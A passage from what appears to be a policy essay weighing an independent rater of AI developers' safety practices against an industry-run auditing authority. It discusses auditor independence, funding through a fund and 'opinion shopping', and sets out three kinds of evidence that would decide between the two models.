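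The case for an independent rater is stronger while those conditions are missing. The rater can grade companies that refuse to join any scheme, and it has no members who can threaten to leave if the criteria get tougher. In the three-developer example, an accurate rating gives even the least careful developer a reason to take some care, and rewards the others for taking more. Publicity can also work quickly. In 2024, after the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses.

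Present raters are far from able to offer an accurate rating, though, because they see so little inside the companies. Outside auditors see more, but the company usually pays them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that the hope of repeat business threatens their independence, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate the payer from the evaluator, including how to collect and distribute the money through a fund. A rater with that kind of funding and an auditor's access would compete more strongly with the industry body than any existing index does.

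Three kinds of evidence would help most in deciding between them. One is whether serious incidents come mainly from the developers with the weakest protections, after accounting for how capable their models are. If they do, a minimum standard that covers every developer is worth having even if the leading developers improve much less as a result. If the incidents come from the leaders, as the Hugging Face attack did, a modest common standard that the leaders already exceed would prevent very few of them.

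Another question is whether better grades bring in money. They do if customers, insurers or recruits favour a developer more after its grade rises, and a better product doesn't explain the change. Without such an effect, an independent rating could influence companies only by embarrassing them or informing lawmakers.

The third is whether industry-backed auditors reach the same conclusions as outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If auditors chosen by the companies found as many problems as auditors assigned by someone else, critics would have less reason to distrust the planned authority. If the company-chosen auditors found far fewer, the authority's certificates would be weak evidence of how careful a company was, however strict the written standard.
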